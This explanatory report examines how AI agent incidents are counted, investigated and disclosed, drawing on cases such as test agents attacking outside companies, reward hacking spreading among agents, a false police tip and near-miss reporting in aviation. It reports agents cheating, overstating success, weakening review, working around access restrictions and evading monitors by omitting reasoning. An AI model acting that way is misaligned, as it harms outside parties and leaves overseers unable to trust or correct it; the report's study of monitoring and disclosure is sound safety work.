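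Benchmarks may also understate harm because agents usually start with a clean environment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their earlier record had been empty. A real project may contain years of other people's shortcuts, so a test that starts with an empty folder could miss a common contributing factor.

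### Searching the logs

Logs of past sessions avoid some of these problems, because nobody designed the sessions to produce a particular failure. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 security-test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. It had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

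Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000. The four incidents involved seven runs, and seven in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower. The second rate is lower because its denominator includes huge numbers of sessions in which an agent probably had no way of reaching an outsider and no reason to attack one, not because the models were safer. Estimating how often a model attacks outsiders when it can would require counting only the runs with open internet access.

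UK AISI's security test comes closer to that, because its agents all had internet access. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (8%). The breakdown in AISI's report implies that these were 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%), and none of the other five models' 44. The overall rate therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model.

AISI also began searching its older tests for similar behaviour. It had scanned about 40,000 transcripts, containing close to four million messages, by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The article doesn't report how many further cases, if any, AISI found, so we can't calculate a rate from it.

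Security tests are a poor guide to everyday coding. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) provides better evidence. Zhang and the research group Transluce used a language model to judge about 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public dataset SWE-chat, agents seriously weakened the monitoring or review of their work in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions, for example by merging code without authorisation. They did so in 0.0% of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions. Agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's.

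Both datasets come from real use, but each on its own would lead to a very different conclusion. The users, tasks and models all differed, and Zhang warns that comparisons between models are unreliable because each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data. The project also looked for two kinds of misconduct chosen in advance. Like a benchmark, a log search provides no information about causes it wasn't designed to find.

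### What a search misses

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Suppose a detector searches 40,000 transcripts and finds no incidents. If its sensitivity is 100%, the true rate is probably below 3 in 40,000, or 0.0075% (the usual 95% upper limit). If its sensitivity is 50%, the limit doubles to 0.015%. If its sensitivity is 1%, the limit is 0.75%, or about one transcript in 133.

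A two-stage search can miss cases at each stage. If the first scan flags 90% of real cases and the review recognises 80% of those, the search finds only 72% of all real cases. Anthropic's first scan looked for signs of internet access, so it might have missed an agent that wiped a database on a private network. The search's result is therefore evidence about attacks on outside systems, but not about destructive actions in general.

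The wider search found all four known incidents, which is a useful but small check. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding every one would be consistent with a sensitivity as low as 40%. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic designed the search after studying them.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a similar check on a monitor that reads agents' transcripts. AISI tested the monitor on examples of cheating that its staff had found by hand, and presents the resulting rates as lower bounds. This is good practice, though cheating that staff found by hand may be easier for a monitor to detect.

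A log search can miss harm in several ways. A monitor may accept the agent's justification, as Anthropic's monitor did when Mythos 5 referred to a simulation. The agent may also write nothing about the act. Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and AISI found that it rarely wrote any for the specific action that counted as cheating. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

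Cases are hardest to find when the transcript looks normal. In the invented incident, for example, the output after the reset includes nothing about lost data. A detector could flag the production credential at step 4, but if the configuration file had no clear label for it, only the database's records would show that anything had gone wrong.

A collection of known cases can make detection look more reliable than it is. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* notes that none of the agents in its list effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that erased the evidence would have been much less likely to appear in the list.

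### Weighting the known cases

A researcher who knows how likely each kind of incident is to be recorded can correct the counts by weighting each recorded case by 1/q, where q is its chance of being recorded. In the example of 1,000 incidents, the public record held 10 cases of defied prohibitions, 3 of vague instructions and 3 of wrong permissions. Their chances of being recorded were 10%, 0.5% and 1% respectively, so dividing each count by its chance gives the true totals of 100, 600 and 300.

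This estimate is unreliable when the chances are small. Nobody has measured these chances for real agent incidents, and if the chance for vague instructions were 0.25% instead of 0.5%, the same three cases would imply 1,200 incidents instead of 600. Even if 0.5% is right, the count of three could easily have been one or eight by luck, so the 95% interval for the total runs from about 120 to 1,750.

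A company with its own logs can make a better estimate, because it can set each session's chance of being reviewed. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of 100,000 sessions, and reviewers confirm 40 incidents among them. The reviewers then check a random 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged sessions and find one more incident. Each session in that sample represents 98 unflagged sessions, so the estimated total is 138 incidents, of which the detector caught only 29%. This estimate is still very uncertain, since finding one incident in the sample is consistent with anything from about 2 to 550 missed incidents. Checking more sessions would reduce that uncertainty, whereas collecting more press reports would not remove their bias. The reviewers would also need records of what happened to the files and databases, or they would miss the same harm the detector misses because it doesn't appear in the session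 logs.

### Comparing two lists

Capture–recapture estimates how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases, with m cases on both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. A small overlap suggests that many cases are on neither list.

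The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect a case's chance of appearing on the other, and that every case has the same chance of appearing on at least one list. Suppose a hosting company's support tickets and a survey of developers each capture 60% of the defied prohibitions, 10% of the vague instructions and 20% of the wrong permissions among the 1,000 incidents. Each list has 60 cases of each cause, or 180 in all. If the lists are independent within each cause, they share 36, 6 and 12 cases, a total of 54. The formula gives 180 × 180 / 54 = 600 incidents, which is 400 too few, because conspicuous cases are more likely to appear on both lists.

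Applying the formula to each cause separately gives the correct totals of 100, 600 and 300. However, the estimate of 600 is based on an overlap of six cases. If developers who open a support ticket are also more willing to answer surveys, the overlap might be 12, and the estimate would drop to 300.

The formula can mislead when the lists are not independent, as with Anthropic's two searches. The July review found three incidents, and the wider search found four, including those three. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that none are missing. But both searches used AI to look for the same kind of event in the same kind of record, and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wider one. Both searches would have missed an incident that left no trace in the text.

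### When nobody knows the reporting rates

A researcher who knows only rough limits on the reporting rates can still work out which rankings of the causes are possible. This table shows the totals that three sets of invented reporting rates would imply, given the same 16 public cases.

| Reporting rates (prohibition, vague, permissions) | Defied prohibition | Vague instructions | Wrong permissions |
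|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 0.5%, 1% | 100 | 600 | 300 |
| 10%, 1%, 0.5% | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 5%, 2%, 2% | 200 | 150 | 150 |

Each cause ranks first in one row of the table, and none of the reporting rates looks absurd. Vague instructions and wrong permissions swap ranks if their reporting rates are swapped. Defied prohibitions rank first if they are only 2.5 times as likely as the other causes to become public.

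There are 10 public cases of defied prohibitions and 3 of vague instructions. Defied prohibitions are therefore the more common cause only if those incidents are less than 10/3, or about 3.3, times as likely to become public as incidents caused by vague instructions. There are four stages between a loss and a database entry, and an advantage of only 35% at each stage multiplies to about 3.3, which is enough to account for the whole difference.

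## Why vendors publish or withhold their investigations

Whether an incident becomes public depends partly on the company that made the agent, which may hold the only complete logs. The company can publish all, part or none of its investigation. The pressures behind that decision also influence which cause the company names, because most incidents have several real causes.

### Reasons to stay silent

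A customer who has lost a database may sue, and a vendor's statement that its agent ignored a clear order would help the customer's case, so it is safer for the vendor to blame the customer's permission settings. Fear of losing business also discourages vendors from admitting faults, although a vendor can more easily admit a fault it is already repairing, as Replit did with its shared database.

Companies often ask lawyers to direct an investigation so that legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, will keep the findings out of court. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed people who handle computer break-ins and found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations or to write no report. As a result, even the company's own engineers may have no written account of the cause.

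Security can be a legitimate reason for delay, because details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had exploited a flaw in another company's software, but it did not name the software, Artifactory, until a week later. Protecting confidentiality can also be a legitimate reason to withhold evidence. In July, Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, and promised to release one with light redactions. But readers need the withheld transcripts to test the company's explanation.

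### When silence stops paying

A vendor gains less from silence once somebody else has revealed the incident. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% after a disclosed attack and 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered a withheld one. Companies seem to have withheld the more serious attacks, so this gap overstates the benefit of disclosing. The paper also estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one occurred.

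The disclosures of summer 2026 had several different triggers.

| Date | Who disclosed | What came before | First explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July | Models fixated on solving a test, with safeguards reduced |
| 30 July | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure | A misconfigured test |
| 4 August | AISI | Its own staff noticed unusual data on 28 July | Several factors, including persistent agents and a lack of live monitoring |
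| 5 August | Meta | A news report based on unnamed sources | A mistake in setting up the test |

### OpenAI's two accounts

Hugging Face had announced that unknown AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July. Hugging Face could describe what the agents had done on its servers, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company published a 23-page account while OpenAI was still promising its own. But only OpenAI had the prompts and reasoning text that could show why the agents went to Hugging Face.

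OpenAI's first statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test called ExploitGym. It also called their abilities state of the art and invited security teams to apply for access to such models. An explanation that emphasises a model's skill can therefore also advertise the model. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI had not explained how failures in its own controls might have allowed the attack. John Schulman, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, asked the company to publish a detailed transcript.

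OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The accompanying technical report adds that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

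OpenAI has now named four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Before the incident, none of its models had solved any of a set of 198 tasks among ExploitGym's 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board during the attack. Other companies can use that finding by checking that their own tests have solutions.

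OpenAI's August account was more embarrassing than its July one, so the company was not simply hiding its faults. It may have known less in July. It also expected scrutiny in August, because METR and another outside organisation, Redwood Research, published their own report on the models' behaviour the same day. But OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and left its handling of early warnings to a separate review, so its report explains why the agents attacked in much more detail than why nobody stopped them sooner.

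### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic began searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI's first statement. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so these incidents might never have become public without OpenAI's example. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other developers to run similar searches.

Publishing after OpenAI also affected how Anthropic explained its incidents. Anthropic listed ways in which they differed from OpenAI's, including that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out. This made a configuration error an attractive cause to name, and Anthropic added faults in the models only later. It attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, a word that blames neither company. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* uses the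 same word and adds that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape".

AISI, which sells no models, was more critical of itself than the vendors were of themselves. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's warning that readers should interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", because its own design choices had encouraged the behaviour. The vendors' first comments also focused on the test. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI's spokesperson says the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic's spokesperson calls for shared standards for test environments. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why Mythos 5 took almost all of the unsanctioned actions.

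Meta had less control over when its incident became public. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. According to Fortune (2026), Meta confirmed the incident after this report. But Fortune dates the report to Thursday 6 August, while The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) says Meta confirmed the incident on Wednesday. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" and attributed the incident to human error in a test environment that Irregular had set up.

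Google confirmed in the autumn that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. A report quoted by Willison says that this happened in an Irregular test and that Irregular was also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Several disclosures made it reasonable to look for a shared weakness in how AI companies commission and check such tests, whereas one alone could have made Irregular's role look like a single misunderstanding. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but a common failure: "they weren't being monitored".

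### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes agents that exploited software flaws, submitted sensitive forms and worked around access restrictions on real websites. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses. It acknowledged that this meant giving less detail about each case.

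The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the department that received the tip. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on their website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the submission marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

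The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. The 81-day delay includes both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. A vendor's report should give the dates of discovery and disclosure separately, so that readers can tell how much of a delay was a failure of monitoring and how much was a decision about disclosure.

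Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation is doubtful for the police tip. The agent was told to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, so its instructions may have called for filling in a form. The fix is retraining if persistence was the cause, but if the task was, the fix is to stop running it on live websites.

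### Amazon's "user error"

When outsiders have no logs, they depend heavily on the vendor's account of an incident, as Amazon's dispute with the press shows. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that an Amazon Web Services outage in December 2025 followed changes that Amazon's engineers had allowed its coding agent, Kiro, to make. Amazon called this a user error. In its published reply, it said the access controls were misconfigured and argued that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

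Both accounts could be accurate, since Kiro may have chosen a harmful change that the access controls should have blocked. But Amazon sells Kiro, and attributing the outage to the engineer's settings protects the product. An investigator could test Amazon's argument by giving Kiro the same request many times in a copy of the system, but only Amazon has the records needed for this test. If Kiro usually chose a harmless change, chance would be part of the explanation. If it usually chose the harmful one, an engineer working without Kiro might well have avoided the outage, even with the same permissions.

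A second dispute, in March 2026, was about outages of Amazon's shopping website and app. CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI had not caused it. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing finding. Investigators who obtain a company's internal report should therefore also ask for earlier drafts.

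### Would the law require a report?

Legal duties could remove some of these choices. The table applies the rules as of December 2026 to an agent that deletes a customer's database. It includes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older privacy law that fits such a case better than the AI laws.

| Rule | Status | Deadline | Does it cover the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Almost certainly not |
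| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | In force | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Only if the loss counts as serious harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Usually 15 days | Probably not, for an ordinary coding agent |
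| GDPR | In force | 72 hours | Yes, if the loss of personal data puts people at risk |

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the loss of a customer database would fall far below the threshold. The developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, so a report can be complete without naming a cause. New York's law is similar in scope but has a shorter deadline.

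Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft of the code required a root cause analysis without explaining how to conduct one. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

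Under GDPR, accidental destruction of personal data counts as a breach. Usually the company that lost the data, not the vendor whose agent deleted it, must notify the regulator. The notification must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the response, but the company may not know why the agent acted as it did.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand records without a special law on AI incidents, because it already polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC could use these powers to obtain evidence that a company would not have volunteered. The powers also give company lawyers a reason to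 remove confident safety claims from public accounts of incidents, since the FTC could treat a false claim as deception.

### What happened when other industries had to disclose

Laws that require companies to disclose data breaches are the closest precedent. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used differences in when US states adopted these laws to estimate that they reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. Companies may have improved their security, or people who were warned may have protected themselves. Warnings would help less with agent incidents, because they can't restore a deleted database.

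Compulsory disclosure can also change behaviour in unwanted ways. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania, and found that hospitals shifted surgery towards healthier patients and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. AI vendors could similarly improve their figures by classifying serious incidents as minor. A law that requires only a count of incidents would make this easier than one that requires the underlying records.

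### Does punishment teach silence?

Two days after Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent the company a letter questioning its safeguards, containment and monitoring. The letter responded to the hacking as well as the disclosure, and the press had already uncovered the hacking, so Meta might have received the letter even without making a statement. Other companies might still conclude that disclosing an incident draws scrutiny.

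A fine can make a vendor more or less likely to disclose an incident, depending on when it applies. Suppose disclosure would cost a vendor $10 million, while being caught hiding the incident would cost $40 million. A vendor that cares only about money will disclose if it sees more than a 25% chance of being caught (10 / 40). A $20 million fine for the incident, whoever reports it, raises the cost of disclosure to $30 million and the cost of being caught to $60 million, so the vendor will disclose only if the chance of being caught exceeds 50% (30 / 60). If the fine is instead $40 million and applies only to concealment, the threshold falls to 12.5% (10 / 80).

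The fear that punishment encourages silence is therefore justified for penalties that are the same whether or not a vendor discloses, but not for penalties on concealment. Even with a fine for concealment, vendors would have a financial reason to hide the incidents that are hardest to notice. If outsiders had only a 5% chance of discovering some quietly corrupted data, the fine would have to exceed $160 million to make disclosure worthwhile.

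A vendor's self-serving first account of an incident can still be valuable if it commits the vendor to claims that others can check. Regulators can protect prompt reporting without accepting the vendor's choice of cause, although opponents argue that voluntary accounts are too self-serving to deserve protection. Anthropic's July explanation of the Claude incidents was favourable to the models, but on 31 August the company blamed them as well. It made this correction itself, using transcripts and models that outsiders did not have. It also used OpenAI's public details to build simulated tests, and thanked OpenAI for sharing them.

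### Three ways to weaken the vendor's control

Independent investigators have less reason than vendors do to prefer a particular cause. Their involvement can also improve the vendor's own investigation. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth incident while preparing material for METR. But METR and Redwood Research work by agreement with the companies, which can refuse access or limit what they investigate. An official investigator with the power to demand records would not need that agreement, but could not examine every case of a deleted database.

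Ezell and colleagues point out that existing incident databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive records such as the agent's chain of thought. If an incident involved both an exposed credential and an agent's mistake, the agent's vendor might mention only the credential, and the customer only the mistake. A standard form would require the prompt, tool outputs, permissions, approval settings and state of the backups, so readers would see all the main contributing factors. A vendor could still write a poor analysis, but readers would notice if a required record were missing.

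Confidential filing would let companies include customer data and unfixed flaws in their reports. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and confidential near-miss schemes also cover events that did no harm. But the public can't compare a confidential report with the vendor's press statement. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing its own summary of the causes, without the sensitive details.

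These remedies work best together. Vendors would confidentially file a standard set of records after any serious loss, and independent investigators would examine the worst cases and a random sample of the others. Without the random sample, a vendor could expect scrutiny only after dramatic incidents and explain the rest however it liked.

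## Near-miss reporting as a correction

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this crash. A similar system for AI agents could record mistakes that do no harm and never reach the press.

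### How pilots report their mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and passed it to NASA the next year. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them. The FAA still helps to pay for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

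1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker files a report online or by post.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days and decide how fully to process it. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix the problem.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify what happened.
4. NASA removes all identifying details and returns the top strip of the form to the reporter as proof of filing.
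5. The reports that analysts selected for full processing enter a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The strip helps to protect the reporter from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence. Pilots therefore have an extra reason to report mistakes that could lose them their licence, which probably makes such mistakes more prominent in the reports than hazards that nobody could be punished for.

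NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem. After an alert in 2023 about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. Of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, 69% came from pilots and 3% from mechanics. These shares depend on how many people do each job, how willing they are to report, and how often they see something go wrong.

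Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and recovered to 106,087 in 2023. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA welcomed the rise since 2020 as a good sign. More reports can result from more flights, more mistakes or more honesty, so voluntary reports can't be used to calculate a rate for any of them.

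### Who reports in medicine

Hospitals have similar gaps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine industries. In one emergency department, staff reports were the most useful for finding new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also helped identify some. Fear of reprisal is a main reason people don't report incidents, and it persists even when reports are anonymous. In the US database for problems with drugs and medical devices, about 90% of reports come from device manufacturers, which are legally required to file them.

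Estimates of the number of near misses per harm also vary widely. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents did no harm, or between four and five for each harmful one. Another estimate that Wei and Heim cite is up to 300 near misses per harm. The gap may come partly from different definitions and partly from near misses that staff never reported.

A developer who watches an agent's session is well placed to report a near miss, but a customer whose record the agent almost erased will usually not know it happened. Where people report also matters. In a European survey of consumers who had problems with products, 81% told the seller or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. If users of agents behave the same way, the company that sells the agent will hear about far more near misses than any regulator.

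### Defining an agent's near miss

Software can only log a near miss that leaves a recognisable trace. Wei and Heim separate a hazard (a dangerous condition in a system), a situation (exposure to that condition), a near miss and a harm. In the invented incident, the credential in the configuration file is a hazard, and the agent's connection to production creates a dangerous situation. A near miss also requires an event such as a destructive command that fails to do damage. The table gives four ways this could have happened at step 9.

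| Near miss | Example | What software can log | What a person may need to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard blocks the command | The credential only allows reading, so the database rejects the reset | The command, its target and the rule that blocked it | Whether the command was a mistake |
| A person refuses it | The developer notices the server's name and denies approval | The request and the refusal | The reason for refusing |
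| The command reaches a copy | The credential leads to a duplicate of the production database | The command and the server's address | Whether the agent had any reason to think it was a copy |
| Somebody reverses it in time | The developer restores a snapshot before any customer needs the data | The deletion, the restoration and their times | Whether anyone suffered harm in between |

A meaningful count requires some rules. Erasing a test database is not a near miss if the task required it. An agent that stops and asks before a risky step has behaved well, so its question shouldn't count either. However, a command that the scaffold intercepted should count. Repeated attempts in one session should count as one near miss, with the number of attempts recorded separately. Otherwise an agent like Mythos 5, which often tried something similar after a denial, would inflate the total.

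As with incidents, a rate also requires a count of the sessions in which each kind of near miss could have occurred.

### Automatic logs and voluntary reports

Automatic capture avoids several of the points at which incidents drop out of the public record, because nobody has to notice the near miss, trace it to an agent or admit an embarrassing mistake. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that a monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories from OpenAI's own coding agents in about five months and consistently did better than reports from employees. About 1,000 conversations led to moderate alerts, but many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the number of alerts is not a count of near misses.

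Automatic logs have selection effects of their own, because they contain only what someone programmed the software to detect. In the original version of the invented incident, the scaffold had no approval rule, so nothing could record a blocked or refused reset. A company with many guards will therefore log many near misses, while a careless one may log none. Coverage can also depend on technical choices. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says that, for customers, both monitoring and automatic stopping depend on how their software sends requests. It also says that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

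Voluntary reports can include events that no rule covers. A developer might realise that an agent would have erased a database if a password had not expired the day before. The developer can also explain what an ambiguous instruction meant, which the trajectory may not show. But voluntary reporting again depends on people noticing the event and not being deterred by fear of blame, so many cases of vague instructions still go unrecorded.

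The two methods work better together. A company could choose a random sample of its automatic records and phone the people involved, as NASA's analysts do. Random sampling would prevent the most talkative users from dominating the sample, and the calls would supply context missing from the records.

### 940 near misses and 16 harms

Suppose a large company logs near misses and harms from two causes for a year.

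| Cause | Near misses | Harms | Share of events that end in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defied prohibition | 40 | 10 | 20% (10 of 50) |
| Vague instructions | 900 | 6 | 0.7% (6 of 906) |

Defied prohibitions account for only 5% of all 956 events but 62.5% of those that ended in harm, so they would look like the main problem if the company counted only harms. Vague instructions lead to dangerous commands 18 times as often as defied prohibitions do, but a defied prohibition is about 30 times as likely to end in harm.

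Sampling error can't explain that difference, because the 95% confidence intervals are about 11–33% for defied prohibitions and 0.3–1.4% for vague instructions. Unrecorded near misses could explain it. But if the company knows about all the harms and all the near misses from vague instructions, the two shares would be equal only if there were 1,500 near misses from defied prohibitions, instead of the 40 in the log.

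The company should therefore find out why its barriers fail when an agent defies a prohibition. Perhaps those agents run overnight, when nobody is there to refuse a command. A new guard that halved the share of defied prohibitions ending in harm would prevent about five harms a year, while clearer instructions that halved the number of events in the other group would prevent about three.

The 0.7% figure depends on the barriers as well as the cause, so its being low is no reason to neglect vague instructions. If human approval stopped 800 of the 900 near misses, and busy developers started to approve commands without reading them, harms could rise from 6 to several hundred.

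Near misses can also increase when a company becomes safer. If the new guard works as hoped, the same 50 defied prohibitions will produce 5 harms and 45 near misses, instead of 10 harms and 40 near misses. A manager who looked only at near misses would think the guard had made things worse.

### Do near misses and disasters have the same causes?

Near misses can help prevent disasters only if the two share causes. NASA (2016) treats incidents as precursors of accidents, an idea much older than ASRS. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 similar accidents with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers have often drawn this ratio as a pyramid and concluded that preventing the accidents at the bottom would also prevent those at the top.

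Critics object that Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check the ratio. The ratio also can't apply to every hazard, since a fall from a roof is much more likely to kill than a fall on a level floor. Preventing falls on level floors does little to prevent falls from roofs. Similarly, preventing slips and cuts does not prevent explosions. BP's refinery in Texas City had an improving record on personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

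The invented company has 4 near misses per harm for defied prohibitions and 150 for vague instructions, so the combined ratio, about 59 to 1, describes neither cause. If the company focused on the cause with the most near misses, it would overlook the cause of most of its harms.

Defenders of near-miss reporting reply that it doesn't need a fixed ratio. The same cause can lead to both near misses and harms, in proportions that depend on the cause and the barriers. The crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 made the same mistake as the crew that hit it. Wei and Heim also cite research from 1999 for the claim that reducing near misses can reduce harms. These are modest reasons for confidence. Investigators looked for an earlier near miss only because the crash had happened, and a company that reduces its near misses may also be improving its safety in other ways.

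The defence is sound for causes that a barrier sometimes stops, but weaker where there is no barrier. Near-miss logs are therefore least informative about the dangers a company has done nothing to prevent. At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway's API erased storage volumes immediately, so an agent that sent the wrong command had little chance of producing a near miss. Such near misses could appear in the record only after Railway added a delay before deletion.

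Investigators can test the assumption more directly with agents than in aviation. They can restore the state before a blocked command in a disposable copy of the system, remove the guard and let the run continue. Suppose an investigator does this with a random 100 of the 900 near misses from vague instructions, and only 30 lead to the loss of data that the user wanted to keep. The company then has about 270 genuine near misses from this cause, and the share ending in harm is about 2.2% (6 of 276), not 0.7%. The investigator can also compare the contributing factors in those 30 runs with those in the six real harms. If all six harms involved a production credential but only one of the 30 runs did, the two groups differ in an important way that the label "vague instructions" doesn't capture.

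### Too many reports, and reasons to distort them

A successful reporting system can receive more reports than its staff can handle. In an older account by InvestigateWest, the director of ASRS said its funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts reviewed every report, but only 20% were fully processed, which included contacting the reporter and adding a summary to the public database. NASA now says the database contains the "most engaging, pertinent reports". Selecting reports this way is sensible for teaching pilots, but it makes the database a poor guide to how common each problem is.

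The number of near-miss reports could be much larger for agents, because software can file one every time a guard blocks a command. A company can group similar cases and prioritize the most dangerous, but it should also fully review a random sample from each group. The sample lets it estimate how many reports are false alarms and check whether it has grouped cases with different causes.

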